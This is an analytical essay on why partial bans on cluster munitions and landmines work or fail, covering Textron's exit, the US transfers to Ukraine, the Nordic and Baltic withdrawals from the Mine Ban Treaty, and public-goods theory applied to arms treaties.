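The 1% rule left only one American cluster munition eligible for export, the CBU-105, made by Textron. Each bomb releases 40 warheads that use sensors to search for vehicles. The Convention on Cluster Munitions would still ban it because its limit is nine warheads per bomb.

Saudi Arabia bought the CBU-105 and used it in Yemen, where investigators found warheads that had failed to explode. In May 2016 the Obama administration suspended deliveries of cluster munitions to the Saudis. A month later the House of Representatives rejected a ban on such deliveries by 216 votes to 204. At the end of August, Textron announced that it would stop making the weapon. It told shareholders that sales depended on foreign customers, that each sale needed approval from the administration and Congress, and that "the current political environment" had made approval hard to get.

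The company's stated reason concerned its customers, which were outside the convention. The convention probably still mattered indirectly. It had helped make members of Congress expect questions about cluster munitions, and with more than 100 members, it closed much of the rest of the market. But the war in Yemen mattered more in this case. Without the reports of dead civilians and failed warheads, Textron would probably have kept its Saudi customer for longer.

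Some investors had left years earlier. Norway's government pension fund, one of the largest shareholders in the world, excluded Textron in January 2009. In 2007 Belgium made it illegal to invest in companies that make cluster munitions, and ten other countries have since passed explicit bans, including Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. The convention doesn't mention investment, but these governments treat it as a form of assistance, which the convention forbids. Others disagree, or think the convention forbids only money meant directly for the weapons.

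National rules also leave gaps. The Dutch rule exempts funds in which the manufacturers make up less than 5% of the value, so an ordinary index fund can hold their shares. In 2018 the Dutch peace organisation PAX still found 88 financial institutions with about $9 billion invested in seven producers. That figure overstates investment in cluster munitions, because it covers whole companies that mostly make other things. Because the weapon is a small part of its business, a large company can stop making it at little cost when investors complain.

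After investors exclude a company, its response depends on whether its government still wants the weapon. ST Engineering, which Norway's fund had excluded in 2002, stopped making both mines and cluster munitions. Hanwha, a South Korean conglomerate that the fund had also excluded, moved its cluster munitions business into a separate company, Korea Defense Industry, in 2020. The move made Hanwha easier for foreign funds to own, while the South Korean army kept its supplier. In October 2024, Korea Defense Industry exhibited the artillery-delivered mine that South Korea now plans to mass-produce.

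The United States remained interested in cluster munitions after Textron stopped making them. No domestic manufacturer was producing them, so it later turned to a foreign one.

### Supplies to Ukraine, Russia and the United States

Since 2023 several governments have supplied the two weapons openly or been caught doing so.

| When | Supplier | Recipient | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to October 2024 | United States | Ukraine | Cluster munitions, in at least seven transfers |
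| November and December 2024 | United States | Ukraine | Anti-personnel mines, in two transfers |
| By 2025 | North Korea | Russia | Cluster munitions |
| Contract of September 2025 | Israel | United States | Cluster munitions, over three years |
| Planned in August 2026 | Turkey | Ukraine | Nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions |

Biden approved the first delivery of cluster munitions to Ukraine because the country was running short of ordinary artillery shells and the United States could not make enough of them. The Pentagon said that up to 2.35% of the bomblets in the shells it was sending would fail to explode, so Biden had to waive the rule against exporting cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1%. The rule had lasted more than 15 years, mainly because no American president had badly wanted to send older cluster munitions to anyone.

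The mine transfers were a more serious breach of the norm. The United States announced the first on 20 November 2024, five days before members of the Mine Ban Treaty met in Cambodia for a review conference. It announced a second on 2 December. It did not disclose the types or numbers of mines. These were the first mine transfers between states that the Monitor had firmly documented since its annual reports began in 1999. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern.

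The United States had never joined the treaty, so it did not break it by supplying mines to Ukraine, but Ukraine was a member and broke it by acquiring them. A ban can control outside exporters by taking away their customers only while those customers keep their promise, and a member under attack may be the most eager buyer of all. Poland may soon become another supplier, since it has talked of exporting some of its new mines to Ukraine, according to Common Dreams.

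In 2025 the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor knew that North Korean cluster munitions had landed in Ukraine, but could not tell whether Russia had acquired them or North Korean troops had fired them. By 2026 it had evidence of transfers to Russia, but not of their dates.

Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped making them, as The National (2026) reports, but five years later it agreed to make them for the United States. In December 2025 the United States also voted for the first time against the yearly UN resolution supporting the convention. Russia was the only other country to vote against it.

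The August 2026 deal involves old weapons. Countries that own American arms need US permission to pass them on, and the State Department told Congress that Turkey planned to send nearly 50,000 cluster munitions to Ukraine through private companies in Turkey, Bulgaria and the United States. Bulgaria, unlike Turkey, Ukraine and the United States, belongs to the convention, so it would have to explain how a Bulgarian company could take part without breaking the ban on transferring cluster munitions or helping others to do so.

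### Transit and foreign stockpiles

Some of the American cluster munitions for Ukraine had already travelled through Germany, a member of the convention. Whether that was illegal depends on the definition of a transfer, which under both treaties involves moving weapons into or out of a country and also handing over ownership and control. An American convoy carrying American shells across Germany hands over neither, so on a narrow reading Germany did not take part in a transfer. Many other members think that letting the weapons through counts as assistance. The narrow reading is hard to reconcile with a promise "never under any circumstances" to help, but Germany had strong reasons for choosing it, since blocking the shells would have meant a dispute with its main ally over supplies to a country under invasion.

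The same question arises when an ally keeps banned weapons at a base on a member's territory. Members had more success getting these weapons removed. The United States removed its anti-personnel mines from Italy, Norway and Spain after those countries joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and took its cluster munitions out of Norway and British territory around 2010. Germany and Japan, however, argued that they did not control the mines at American bases. The United States complied where governments insisted, probably because it could easily store the weapons elsewhere, whereas a shipment to a war is harder to reroute.

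Members also have trouble enforcing the ban at their own trade fairs. Indian and South Korean companies promoted cluster munitions at the Eurosatory arms exhibition near Paris in June 2024, although French law and the convention both forbid it.

### Fighting beside a non-member

Alliances raise a more difficult problem. A treaty member's officers may share a headquarters with Americans, choose targets with them and call in their aircraft for support. If any of this led to a cluster strike, a strict ban on assistance could make the officers criminals.

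Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, negotiated in Dublin, allows members to cooperate militarily with non-members that "might engage in activities prohibited" to members. The ban still covers everything a member does itself, and a member may not expressly ask for cluster munitions when it alone controls the choice of munition. So a Dutch officer under fire could ask an American pilot for air support and leave the choice of bomb to the pilot, but could not order a cluster strike.

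The article probably made it possible for some of America's closest allies to join. It also weakened their duty to discourage use, because a country has little reason to give up a weapon if its allies will keep fighting beside it anyway. Canada went furthest in using this permission. The first draft of its law would have let Canadian soldiers on exchange with an ally use cluster munitions themselves. Parliament removed that part, but a Canadian officer serving with the Americans may still direct an operation in which American forces use them.

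The Mine Ban Treaty has no such article, so each member decides for itself what counts as prohibited assistance. For years this hardly mattered in Europe, because almost every NATO country belonged to the treaty and the United States was not laying mines there. Finland has now left the treaty, but Sweden, which leads the NATO land force intended for Finland, is still a member.

In November 2026 FOI, the Swedish Defence Research Agency, published a study by Anna Savolainen of how Finland's reintroduction of anti-personnel mines affects the Swedish and Finnish armies. Under Sweden's current interpretation of the landmine ban, its soldiers may not help plan any activity that will involve anti-personnel mines. They also may not transport the mines or operate in sectors where the Finns have laid them, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland's mine reintroduction creates legal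 hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026). Swedish soldiers who break these rules could be prosecuted.

There is little time to settle this, because the Finnish army intends to start by fitting tripwires to directional mines it already owns. The treaty allows these mines as long as a soldier fires them, but it bans them with tripwires, so Finland can have banned mines before any new factory opens. Training was likely to begin in late 2026, and FOI thinks the mines could be fully operational by the end of 2027.

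FOI concludes that the allies will quickly have to reconcile military needs with the law. Finland could keep its mines out of the sectors where Swedish troops would fight, in which case Sweden's treaty membership would restrain Finland even though Finland has left the treaty. Or Sweden could interpret the word "assist" more loosely, as other members have done for the United States. The looser interpretation seems more likely if Finland regards the mines as essential, because both countries care more about being able to fight together than about reading the treaty strictly.

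## Why are some members leaving?

Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty, and they had joined when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely. The war in Ukraine made an invasion seem much more plausible and revived the military case for mines, although the evidence for that case is mixed.

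### Five exits in eight weeks

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025. It was the first state to withdraw from a treaty on humanitarian law, according to *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen om uppsägning av konventionen om förbud mot användning* (2025), the Finnish Government's bill to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. On 18 March the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and on 1 April Finland's leaders decided to prepare to leave it too.

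Human Rights Watch (2025) lists the dates on which the five gave notice. Each left six months later.

| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

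Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave the landmine ban treaty, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*. The Baltic parliaments also voted to leave by large majorities.

These governments had been watching one another for months. In November 2024 Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, told his Nordic and Baltic colleagues about "a serious discussion on landmines" in his country. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, said Estonia was "following the Finnish lead", according to an AFP story on SpaceWar. But the other four announced their plans two weeks before Finland did.

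Leaving as a group probably made it politically easier for each country. The Finnish Government reported that it had come under pressure to stay in the treaty before it announced its decision, but that many states, including allies, showed understanding afterwards. At least 22 members, the UN Secretary-General and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern about the withdrawals, and at least 80,000 Europeans signed a petition against them, but none of the five countries reversed its decision.

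### The withdrawal clause and Ukraine's suspension

A member that wants to leave the Mine Ban Treaty must notify all the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and fully explain its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the country is at war on that date, it has to keep obeying the treaty until the war ends. A country that leaves still has its other obligations, so Finland must still follow the CCW's rules on marking minefields and making mines detectable.

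The wartime rule stops a government from leaving the treaty when it is most tempted to lay mines. But it also gives a government that fears an invasion a good reason to leave early, because it will be too late to leave after an attack. If Russia had invaded one of the five during its six months' notice, that country would have had to fight without anti-personnel mines or break the treaty.

Ukraine could not lawfully leave the Ottawa Treaty because it was already at war. Instead, on 21 July 2025, it announced that it was suspending its obligations until the war with Russia ended. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" (quoted in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026).

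Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow a suspension, and several states have sent objections to the UN. The ban applies even in wartime, and the withdrawal clause sets rules for members at war. Those rules would be pointless if a member at war could suspend the treaty instead.

Ukraine could argue that the general law of treaties sometimes lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. But this applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, and the negotiators clearly foresaw war, since they wrote a special rule for members at war. The objectors therefore have the better legal case, but they cannot impose a penalty, and few of them would want to punish a country under invasion.

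Ukraine's suspension may do the treaty more harm than the five withdrawals. After a withdrawal, the remaining members are still bound by the same rule. But if other governments accept a suspension, they accept that the ban can lapse during a war, when it matters most.

### Why Finland gave up its mines and then wanted them back

Finland joined the landmine treaty 13 years after it took effect, and its army never recommended joining. In 2003 a working group of officials and officers concluded that mines had military advantages and suited a conscript army because they are simple to use. The group added that mines would matter less if Finland stopped planning for a large-scale attack. Its final report the next year contained no joint recommendations, because the defence and foreign ministries disagreed about when to join, how to replace the mines and what the consequences of joining would be.

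Finland's government decided in 2004 to join the landmine ban in 2012, which left time to buy other weapons. It wanted to reconcile national defence with its support for arms control and humanitarian law. Majamaa (2017), in *A Small Sacrifice for Security*, interpreted this as reflecting a broader idea of security, in which a small state's vital interests depend on a strong international community. Finland decided to join even though Russia had refused and most people involved believed that Finland's defence relied on mines.

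Before it joined the Mine Ban Treaty, Finland had 1,029,763 anti-personnel mines. About 800,000 of them were small mines meant to make it harder for enemy soldiers to clear a minefield by hand. Between 2012 and 2015, Finland destroyed all its anti-personnel mines except for a stock it kept for training. The government spent about 200 million euros on replacements, including anti-tank mines, drones and night-vision equipment. According to the Finnish Parliament's Defence Committee's *Utlåtande FsUU 4/2025 rd* (2025), another 100 million euros went on heavy rocket launchers, whose range of ammunition includes cluster munitions. Finland has never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so it could legally replace its mines partly with launchers that can fire these weapons, which are also indiscriminate.

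In 2012 the Finnish government told parliament that the threat of large-scale military force was small but could not be ruled out entirely. By 2024 it was saying that Finland must always be able to cope with extensive warfare lasting several years. The 2003 working group had said that the value of mines depended on how serious this threat was, so the army could now use the group's reasoning to ask for them back.

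Anna Savolainen's study for FOI similarly attributes Finland's reversal above all to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. It also lists political changes in the United States and Finland, and Finland's demographic and economic conditions. The last two presumably matter because a country with few young people to call up has more use for a cheap weapon that nobody has to operate.

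The Finnish Parliament's Defence Committee argued that joining NATO in 2023 had not reduced Finland's need for a strong national defence, because NATO itself requires one. It added that foreign help for Ukraine had not always arrived in time or in large enough quantities. The initiative to leave the mine ban came from the front-line states, not NATO headquarters. Savolainen, as quoted by Nordic Defence Sector, calls it "an unusual case of bottom-up-induced strategic revision".

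The invasion of Ukraine did not change Finnish policy at once. In February 2023, a year after it began, a parliamentary committee rejected a citizens' initiative to leave the treaty, on the ground that such initiatives can only propose laws. In the summer of 2024, the defence minister asked the armed forces for a new study of their needs. Once the government decided to leave, officials drafted the bill in six weeks, over four meetings.

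The defence committee's one dissenter, Timo Furuholm of the Left Alliance, thought this was too hasty. He wrote that the armed forces had seen no point in bringing mines back, since other weapons had replaced them, and that nobody had shown that the military benefit would outweigh the damage to Finland's foreign policy. The government had already conceded part of his argument in its bill, where it warned that leaving broke with Finland's consistent support for arms control and that other states might find it easier to abandon such treaties once a country like Finland had done so.

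### The plan for one million mines

Finland now plans to buy one million domestically made anti-personnel mines, roughly the number it had before joining the treaty, for about 100 million euros. Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the Finnish military's newspaper, describes two types, one triggered by pressure and the other by a tripwire. In October 2026 the army had not yet signed any contracts. It hopes to sign them by the end of 2027, start production by 2028 and receive the last deliveries in the 2030s.

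The new mines will cost 100 euros each, several times as much as the simple ones of the 1990s, but they are still cheap for modern weapons. The army has started training without waiting for them. *In Finland's forests, soldiers re-learn how to lay anti-personnel mines* (Rabechault, 2026) reported that by early February 2026, less than a month after Finland left the treaty, conscripts in Kajaani were stretching tripwires between pine trees.

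About six Finnish companies could make the mines, and several have shown interest. But the defence committee warned that a company known for making mines might lose customers for its other products in countries that disapprove of mines. The committee wanted the armed forces to lead development and offer long contracts to willing firms. So some stigma has survived Finland's exit from the treaty, but the state can compensate for it by guaranteeing orders.

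The government promises to use mines responsibly. The army will keep them in storage in peacetime, and the president must approve their use. Soldiers should normally lay them on Finnish soil, in areas that civilians have left, and record where each minefield is. Frank Johansson, the head of Amnesty Finland, says in Counter-IED Report's *Finland’s planned exit from landmine ban draws sharp criticism from Amnesty* that "there is no such thing as responsible use of landmines." UNICEF Finland adds that countries with many civilian victims use the same precautions.

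Even the Finnish Government came close to agreeing with them. Its bill says that there is hardly any reported practice of responsible mine use in the armed conflicts of recent decades. Finland has a better chance than most countries of using mines responsibly, because it would be mining its own land and would have to live there afterwards. But its plan depends on keeping careful records and putting up fences, and soldiers retreating under fire may not have time to do either.

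### Would mines stop a Russian attack?

Finnish officers want anti-personnel mines to support other defences by slowing an attack, steering enemy troops into places where artillery can hit them, and making anti-tank mines harder to remove. The country's few roads and difficult terrain leave an attacker few good routes, and its border with Russia, at about 1,340 kilometres, is too long for Finland to post soldiers everywhere. Mines also keep working under radio jamming that can disable more advanced weapons.

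The war in Ukraine seems to support this. According to the defence committee, Russian minefields, trenches and other obstacles made it very difficult for Ukrainian forces to break through in their summer 2023 counter-offensive. The committee also concluded that Russian commanders accept heavy losses and rely on large numbers of infantry, the troops that anti-personnel mines are designed to hit. Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, said that drones had not replaced traditional weapons (Ukrinform, *Finland plans to produce anti-personnel mines*).

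*Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a 1996 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), is still the best-known evidence against mines. It found that they had hardly affected the outcome of wars and that armies had rarely used them in line with international law. Senior officers from eight countries, many with long experience of mine warfare, met in Geneva that February and unanimously endorsed its conclusions. In 2004 a group of ten officers, including some from Ukraine and the United States, reviewed the study and reaffirmed it. According to the ICRC, they went further and said that using anti-personnel mines was "not justifiable under any circumstances".

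The ICRC study does not fully answer the Finnish argument. Few single weapons decide a war, and a minefield that delays an invasion by three days may be worth having even if it does not change the result. The ICRC was also campaigning against mines when it convened the meeting of officers, and the second group met at a summit of the treaty's supporters. Officers who favored mines may have been less likely to attend either meeting. Both reviews also took place long before the war in Ukraine.

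The lessons from Ukraine are less clear than Finnish politicians suggest. The Russian defences of 2023 combined anti-personnel mines with anti-tank mines, trenches, artillery and drones. Of these, the treaty bans only anti-personnel mines, and nobody knows how well the defences would have held without them. The committee itself wrote that defenders in Ukraine succeeded when they combined mines with other weapons.

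Ukraine's own choices are probably better evidence that the mines are useful. In 2024, after more than two years of fighting, its government asked the United States for anti-personnel mines, knowing that accepting them would break the treaty. Its commanders evidently thought the weapons Ukraine could legally use were not enough. That does not prove they were right, since an army short of soldiers and shells might ask even for weapons of little use.

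The treaty already allowed Finland to lay anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices and set up directional charges for soldiers to fire. The new mines don't need anyone there to set them off, so they can cover ground that the army cannot watch. The defence committee put even more weight on "mine fear", the effect on soldiers of knowing that any step could kill them, and insisted that no other weapon could replace it. Fear is hard to measure, and the army's full study is secret, so outsiders cannot check how much it expects to gain. The mines would probably slow an attack and kill some of the attackers, but it is uncertain whether they would add much to the weapons Finland already has.

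### Neighbours that stayed and countries that joined

The Finnish case suggests a general weakness of bans that leave out a member's most likely enemy. While an attack seems unlikely, a government gives up little by joining and gains a reputation for supporting humanitarian law. Once an attack seems possible, membership means facing an enemy who can use a weapon that the member cannot. The dates fit this pattern, since all five countries joined before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, as did Ukraine, in 2005.

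At the start of 2025, eight members of the landmine treaty bordered Russia. Five have since left and Ukraine has declared that it is suspending the treaty, so only Belarus and Norway still accept it in full. Belarus is Russia's ally and has no reason to prepare for a Russian invasion. Norway has stayed even though it does have reason to prepare for one.

Geography may partly explain the difference. Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, so minefields would do less for its defence than for Finland's. Norway's reputation is also more closely tied to the bans, since it hosted the final talks on the landmine treaty and launched the process that led to the cluster-munition treaty. It is hard to tell which reason matters more, but Norway's case shows that a country can border Russia and remain in both treaties.

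Fear of Russia does not explain the timing well either. None of the five left when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, or in the three years after its full invasion of Ukraine. They gave notice only after the fighting of 2023 had made minefields look effective and several neighbours were ready to leave together. The change of American president in January 2025 probably also contributed by making Europeans less sure of American help.

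Meanwhile, other countries have kept joining. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, but they are remote Pacific states with no hostile neighbour, so they gave up almost nothing. Lebanon joined later, even though it borders Israel, which is outside the treaty and has fought several wars on Lebanese soil. A dangerous neighbour outside the ban is therefore not always enough to keep a country from joining. But Lebanon's army probably never expected minefields to stop Israel, whose strength lies in its air force, and membership may bring foreign help to clear the country's many old mines.

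Lebanon and Finland both have a powerful neighbour outside the treaty, but only Finland's army thinks mines would help against that neighbour. That belief could spread to countries still in the treaty. *Slutreplik*, published in the Swedish officers' magazine *Officerstidningen* in September 2026 as a reply to the head of the Swedish Red Cross, argues that anti-personnel mines are a "necessary evil" in ground combat. Sweden has no land border with Russia, but its troops are supposed to help defend Finland.

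The Finnish Government wrote in its withdrawal bill that it could consider rejoining the landmine ban if the security situation improved. If Finland rejoined, it would have four years to destroy its mines for a second time.

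## When does a ban work without its most important parties?

A ban can do a lot of good without the most powerful states if each member's restraint removes some of the harm whatever the others do, but it does very little if one holdout can undo everybody else's work. By this test, anti-personnel mines are close to the best case for a partial ban. Even then, the result depends on how much of the danger comes from the ban's members, and a treaty with many members may cover only a small share of it.

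### Three ways that efforts combine

The distinction comes from Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), an economics article about public goods, which benefit everyone, including people who did nothing to provide them. Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount of a public good sometimes depends only on the smallest or the largest contribution, whereas economists had usually assumed it was the sum of all contributions. In the table, X is the amount of the good that everyone gets, and x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n actors.

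| Problem | Formula | Everyday example | Example between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Neighbours clear litter from a park, and every bag helps | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
| Weakest-link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | A convoy sails at the speed of its slowest ship | Eradicating a disease |
| Best-shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Lost hikers need only one working phone | Inventing a vaccine |

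The examples involving states come from Scott Barrett's *Critical Factors for Providing Transnational Public Goods* (2006), which applies Hirshleifer's types to international agreements. According to Jonathan Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009), Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) places these types on a spectrum, from goods that a single country can supply to goods that need every country.

A holdout hardly matters in a best-shot problem. Researchers in the United States developed both polio vaccines for American patients, and the rest of the world then used them. In a weakest-link problem, one holdout can ruin the effort, because a disease that survives in one country can spread again. Barrett therefore doubts that an ordinary treaty, which states are free to ignore, suits such problems. The World Health Organization partly avoids this difficulty by making its regulations binding on every member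 that does not explicitly reject them.

Hirshleifer nevertheless found that weakest-link problems are easier in one respect, because nobody can leave the work to others without getting a worse result themselves. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) supported this with experiments in which people free rode least in weakest-link games and most in best-shot games.

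This advantage disappears if one actor does not care about the result. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a study prompted by computer security, finds that when actors differ in a weakest-link problem, the one with the least to gain relative to the burden of contributing sets the level of reliability for everyone, and adding more actors makes the system less reliable. For a weapons ban, that actor would be a government that thinks it needs the weapon.

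Members of a partial ban may still be able to protect themselves from the holdouts. Hirshleifer's main example was a low-lying island where each owner builds part of the sea wall and the water comes in over the lowest part. Michael Brooks objected in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a careful owner could build a wall around their own land. If two people each own half of a square island, this wall is only 50% longer than the owner's stretch of coast. So it makes sense to check whether members could shield themselves, and what that would take, before dismissing a partial ban.

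### Why mines are close to a summation problem

The annual casualty count is a sum of local harms, because mines mostly stay where they are laid. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's preliminary figures for 2025 include 497 casualties in Afghanistan, 296 in Nigeria and 136 in Colombia, and mines in one of these countries do not injure anyone in the other two. When Croatia finished clearing its known minefields, Croatian farmers became safer even though Myanmar's army was still laying mines.

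Most of the benefit of clearing mines also stays in the country that clears them. A government with minefields is not tempted to leave the work to its neighbours, because their clearance will not make its own land safe. By contrast, a country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the whole world, so it is tempted to let others do the cutting.

The fit isn't perfect. In a correction to the original article, Hirshleifer (1985) gave a formula for cases between summation and weakest-link:

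X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the contributions are ordered from smallest to largest, each with a weight w. The problem is pure summation if every weight is 1, and pure weakest-link if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. A mined road is near the weakest-link end, since traders cannot use it until the last stretch is safe. Casualties across different countries are much closer to summation.

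A country's willingness to join, however, can depend on what other countries do. Barrett's book has a separate category, mutual restraint, for agreements not to do something. The research group AI Impacts (2016), which reproduces Barrett's classification, puts nuclear non-proliferation in this category and calls it difficult because many countries have strong reasons to keep a nuclear deterrent. Mines create a milder version of the same problem. Finland could make its own land safe without Russia's cooperation, but its willingness to stay in the treaty depended on what it expected the Russian army to do.

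Some countries also have far more casualties than others. MAG's *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025) reports 2,029 casualties in Myanmar and 1,015 in Syria for 2024. Neither country belongs to the treaty, and together they account for almost half of the world total.

### An invented example: the share of the danger

A made-up example shows how much this concentration matters. Suppose ten actors each have a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them does is 0.98¹⁰, or about 81.7%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 18.3%. If eight of them join a ban and stop the banned activity, the risk falls to 1 − 0.98², or about 4.0%.

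Now suppose two of the actors are much more dangerous, with a chance of 8% each, and the other eight have only 0.5% each. The joint risk is 1 − (0.92² × 0.995⁸), or about 18.7%, almost the same as before. But if the eight safer actors stop, the risk falls only to 15.4%.

A ban can also push some of the restricted activity from members to non-members, which economists call leakage. If leakage raises each holdout's chance from 8% to 8.5%, the risk after the ban is about 16.3%.

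| Invented case | Risk before the ban | Risk after eight actors stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal actors at 2% | 18.3% | 4.0% |
| Two holdouts at 8%, eight members at 0.5% | 18.7% | 15.4% |
| The same, with leakage raising each holdout to 8.5% | 18.7% | 16.3% |

In every case, eight of the ten actors join, so the ban covers 80% of countries, and the individual chances add up to 20 percentage points before the ban. The eight that join account for 16 of those points when all ten actors are equal, but only four when the two holdouts are the most dangerous. The share of the danger that a ban covers therefore matters much more than the share of countries. If the two dangerous actors stopped and the other eight carried on, the risk would fall to 3.9%, about as low as when eight equal actors stop.

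Leakage that raises each holdout's chance by half a percentage point cancels more than a quarter of what the ban achieved. If leakage raised that chance to about 9.8%, the ban would achieve nothing.

When several actors could each cause a disaster by accident, each one that stops lowers the risk, because small chances of separate accidents nearly add up. Ten chances of 2% give an 18.3% chance of at least one accident, close to their sum of 20%. The weakest-link formula, in which everyone's safety depends on the least protected country, fits better when an attacker looks for that country, because more protection in one place then only shifts the attack to another. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in the weakest-link category because a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others.

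All these figures assume that the actors' risks are independent, so that a disaster caused by one doesn't change the chance of a disaster caused by another. That assumption may be wrong. If all ten equal actors relied on the same faulty design and would always fail in the same year, the joint risk would be 2% whether ten of them continued or only two, so the eight who stopped would not have reduced it.

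The risk also recurs every year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 87% with ten equal actors and about 33% with two, which is much lower but still a serious danger. A partial ban of this kind mainly provides time to bring in the holdouts or make the activity safer.

### How the ozone treaty dealt with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how a treaty can raise its share of the danger. It addressed a summation problem, since the damage depends on total emissions. Barrett reproduces estimates that the US Environmental Protection Agency made in 1988 of how much ozone the world would lose:

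| By | No controls | United States alone follows the protocol | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 2050 | 15.7% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| 2100 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.2% |

Acting alone, the United States would have prevented about a third of the loss expected by 2050 but almost none of the loss expected by 2100. The agency still estimated that the benefits to the United States would be 65 times the cost. So restraint by a few can be well worth the cost and still leave most of the problem unsolved.

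Leakage was a danger here because pollution rules raise costs for companies in member countries and give companies elsewhere an advantage. Emissions may then fall in member countries and rise elsewhere. The problem is worse for fishing treaties. When members of the Atlantic tuna convention catch less, the fish recover and outsiders have more reason to catch them. Some owners also register their boats in a country outside the agreement.

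The Montreal Protocol addressed this by barring members from trading the chemicals, or products containing them, with non-members. As more countries joined, the market left to outsiders shrank, until staying out cost them more than complying. Barrett argues that the threat was believable because restricting trade kept members' own industries from losing business to outsiders. From 1990 the treaty also paid developing countries for the extra costs of complying, which made joining more attractive.

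Trade restrictions work less well against a country with a large economy. The tuna convention has imposed them too, but a country that can sell its fish at home or to other non-members can ignore them. The United States, Russia, China and India all have large home markets. In an article on climate treaties, Barrett also warned that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

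The ozone problem was also unusually easy to solve. Anomaly thinks Barrett gives too much credit to the treaty's design, because companies had fairly cheap and effective substitutes for the chemicals, while replacing fossil fuels costs far more. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that scientists agreed on the cause and that, for most countries, the expected benefits outweighed the costs. These advantages weaken the case for treating Montreal as a general model, although cheap substitutes alone would not have kept factories from moving to countries outside the treaty.

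The Mine Ban Treaty's ban on trading mines puts little pressure on the major powers, which can make their own and never earned much from exporting them. To copy the ozone treaty, members would have had to restrict trade in goods the holdouts wanted to buy or sell, which would have meant a trade dispute with the world's largest economies over a weapon that costs a few dollars.

Oil tankers are a more encouraging case. From the 1920s governments tried to limit how much oil ships could release at sea, but they could not catch offenders in open water. In the 1970s they instead required tankers to have separate tanks for oil and ballast water, which inspectors can easily check. Ports could turn away tankers without them, and a tanker is worth more the more ports it can enter. By November 2003 the parties to the agreement accounted for almost 97% of the world's shipping tonnage. Members of a partial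 regime have this kind of power when they control something outsiders need, but an army can lay mines on its own border without using anyone else's port.

### Who must join before a treaty starts

Many treaties contain a minimum-participation clause, which keeps them from taking effect until enough states have ratified. The Mine Ban Treaty required ratification by any 40 states. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the listed chemicals.

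Under a clause like Montreal's, early members don't have to make sacrifices while most of the danger continues. The clause also strengthens the trade restrictions, because a large share of the market is inside the treaty from the first day. But the biggest users can block the treaty by staying out. Even a less demanding clause can give one state a great deal of power. After the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the protocol could not take effect without Russia.

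If the mine ban had included a similar clause, requiring members to hold two thirds of the world's stockpile, it would probably never have taken effect, because some of the largest stockpiles belonged to states that stayed out. The roughly 55 million mines that members have destroyed might still be in storage. Counting countries was the better choice because each country's restraint on mines helps by itself. In a weakest-link problem, counting countries would let a treaty take effect with little chance of working.

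### Norms that spread from state to state

Supporters of partial bans hope that early members will eventually change what other governments consider normal. The standard account, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), divides the life of a successful norm into three stages. First, campaigners persuade a group of leading states to adopt the norm. Then it "cascades" as other states copy the leaders to win approval at home and abroad, to fit in and to think well of themselves. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

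Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a norm rarely cascades until about a third of all states have accepted it. Women's suffrage reached that point in 1930. Campaigners had needed more than 80 years to win over 20 states, all with strong domestic suffrage movements. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years, some without any domestic pressure. The mine ban moved much faster. Sixty states, roughly a third of the total, supported it by May 1997, and 122 signed it that December.

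The one-third figure is a rough pattern from a few cases. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that nobody had explained why norms tip or could predict when. They also thought it mattered which states joined, and called a state "critical" if the norm could not achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain, which both made mines, decided in mid-1997 to support the treaty and may have helped to start the cascade. The cascade happened even though the United States refused to support the treaty.

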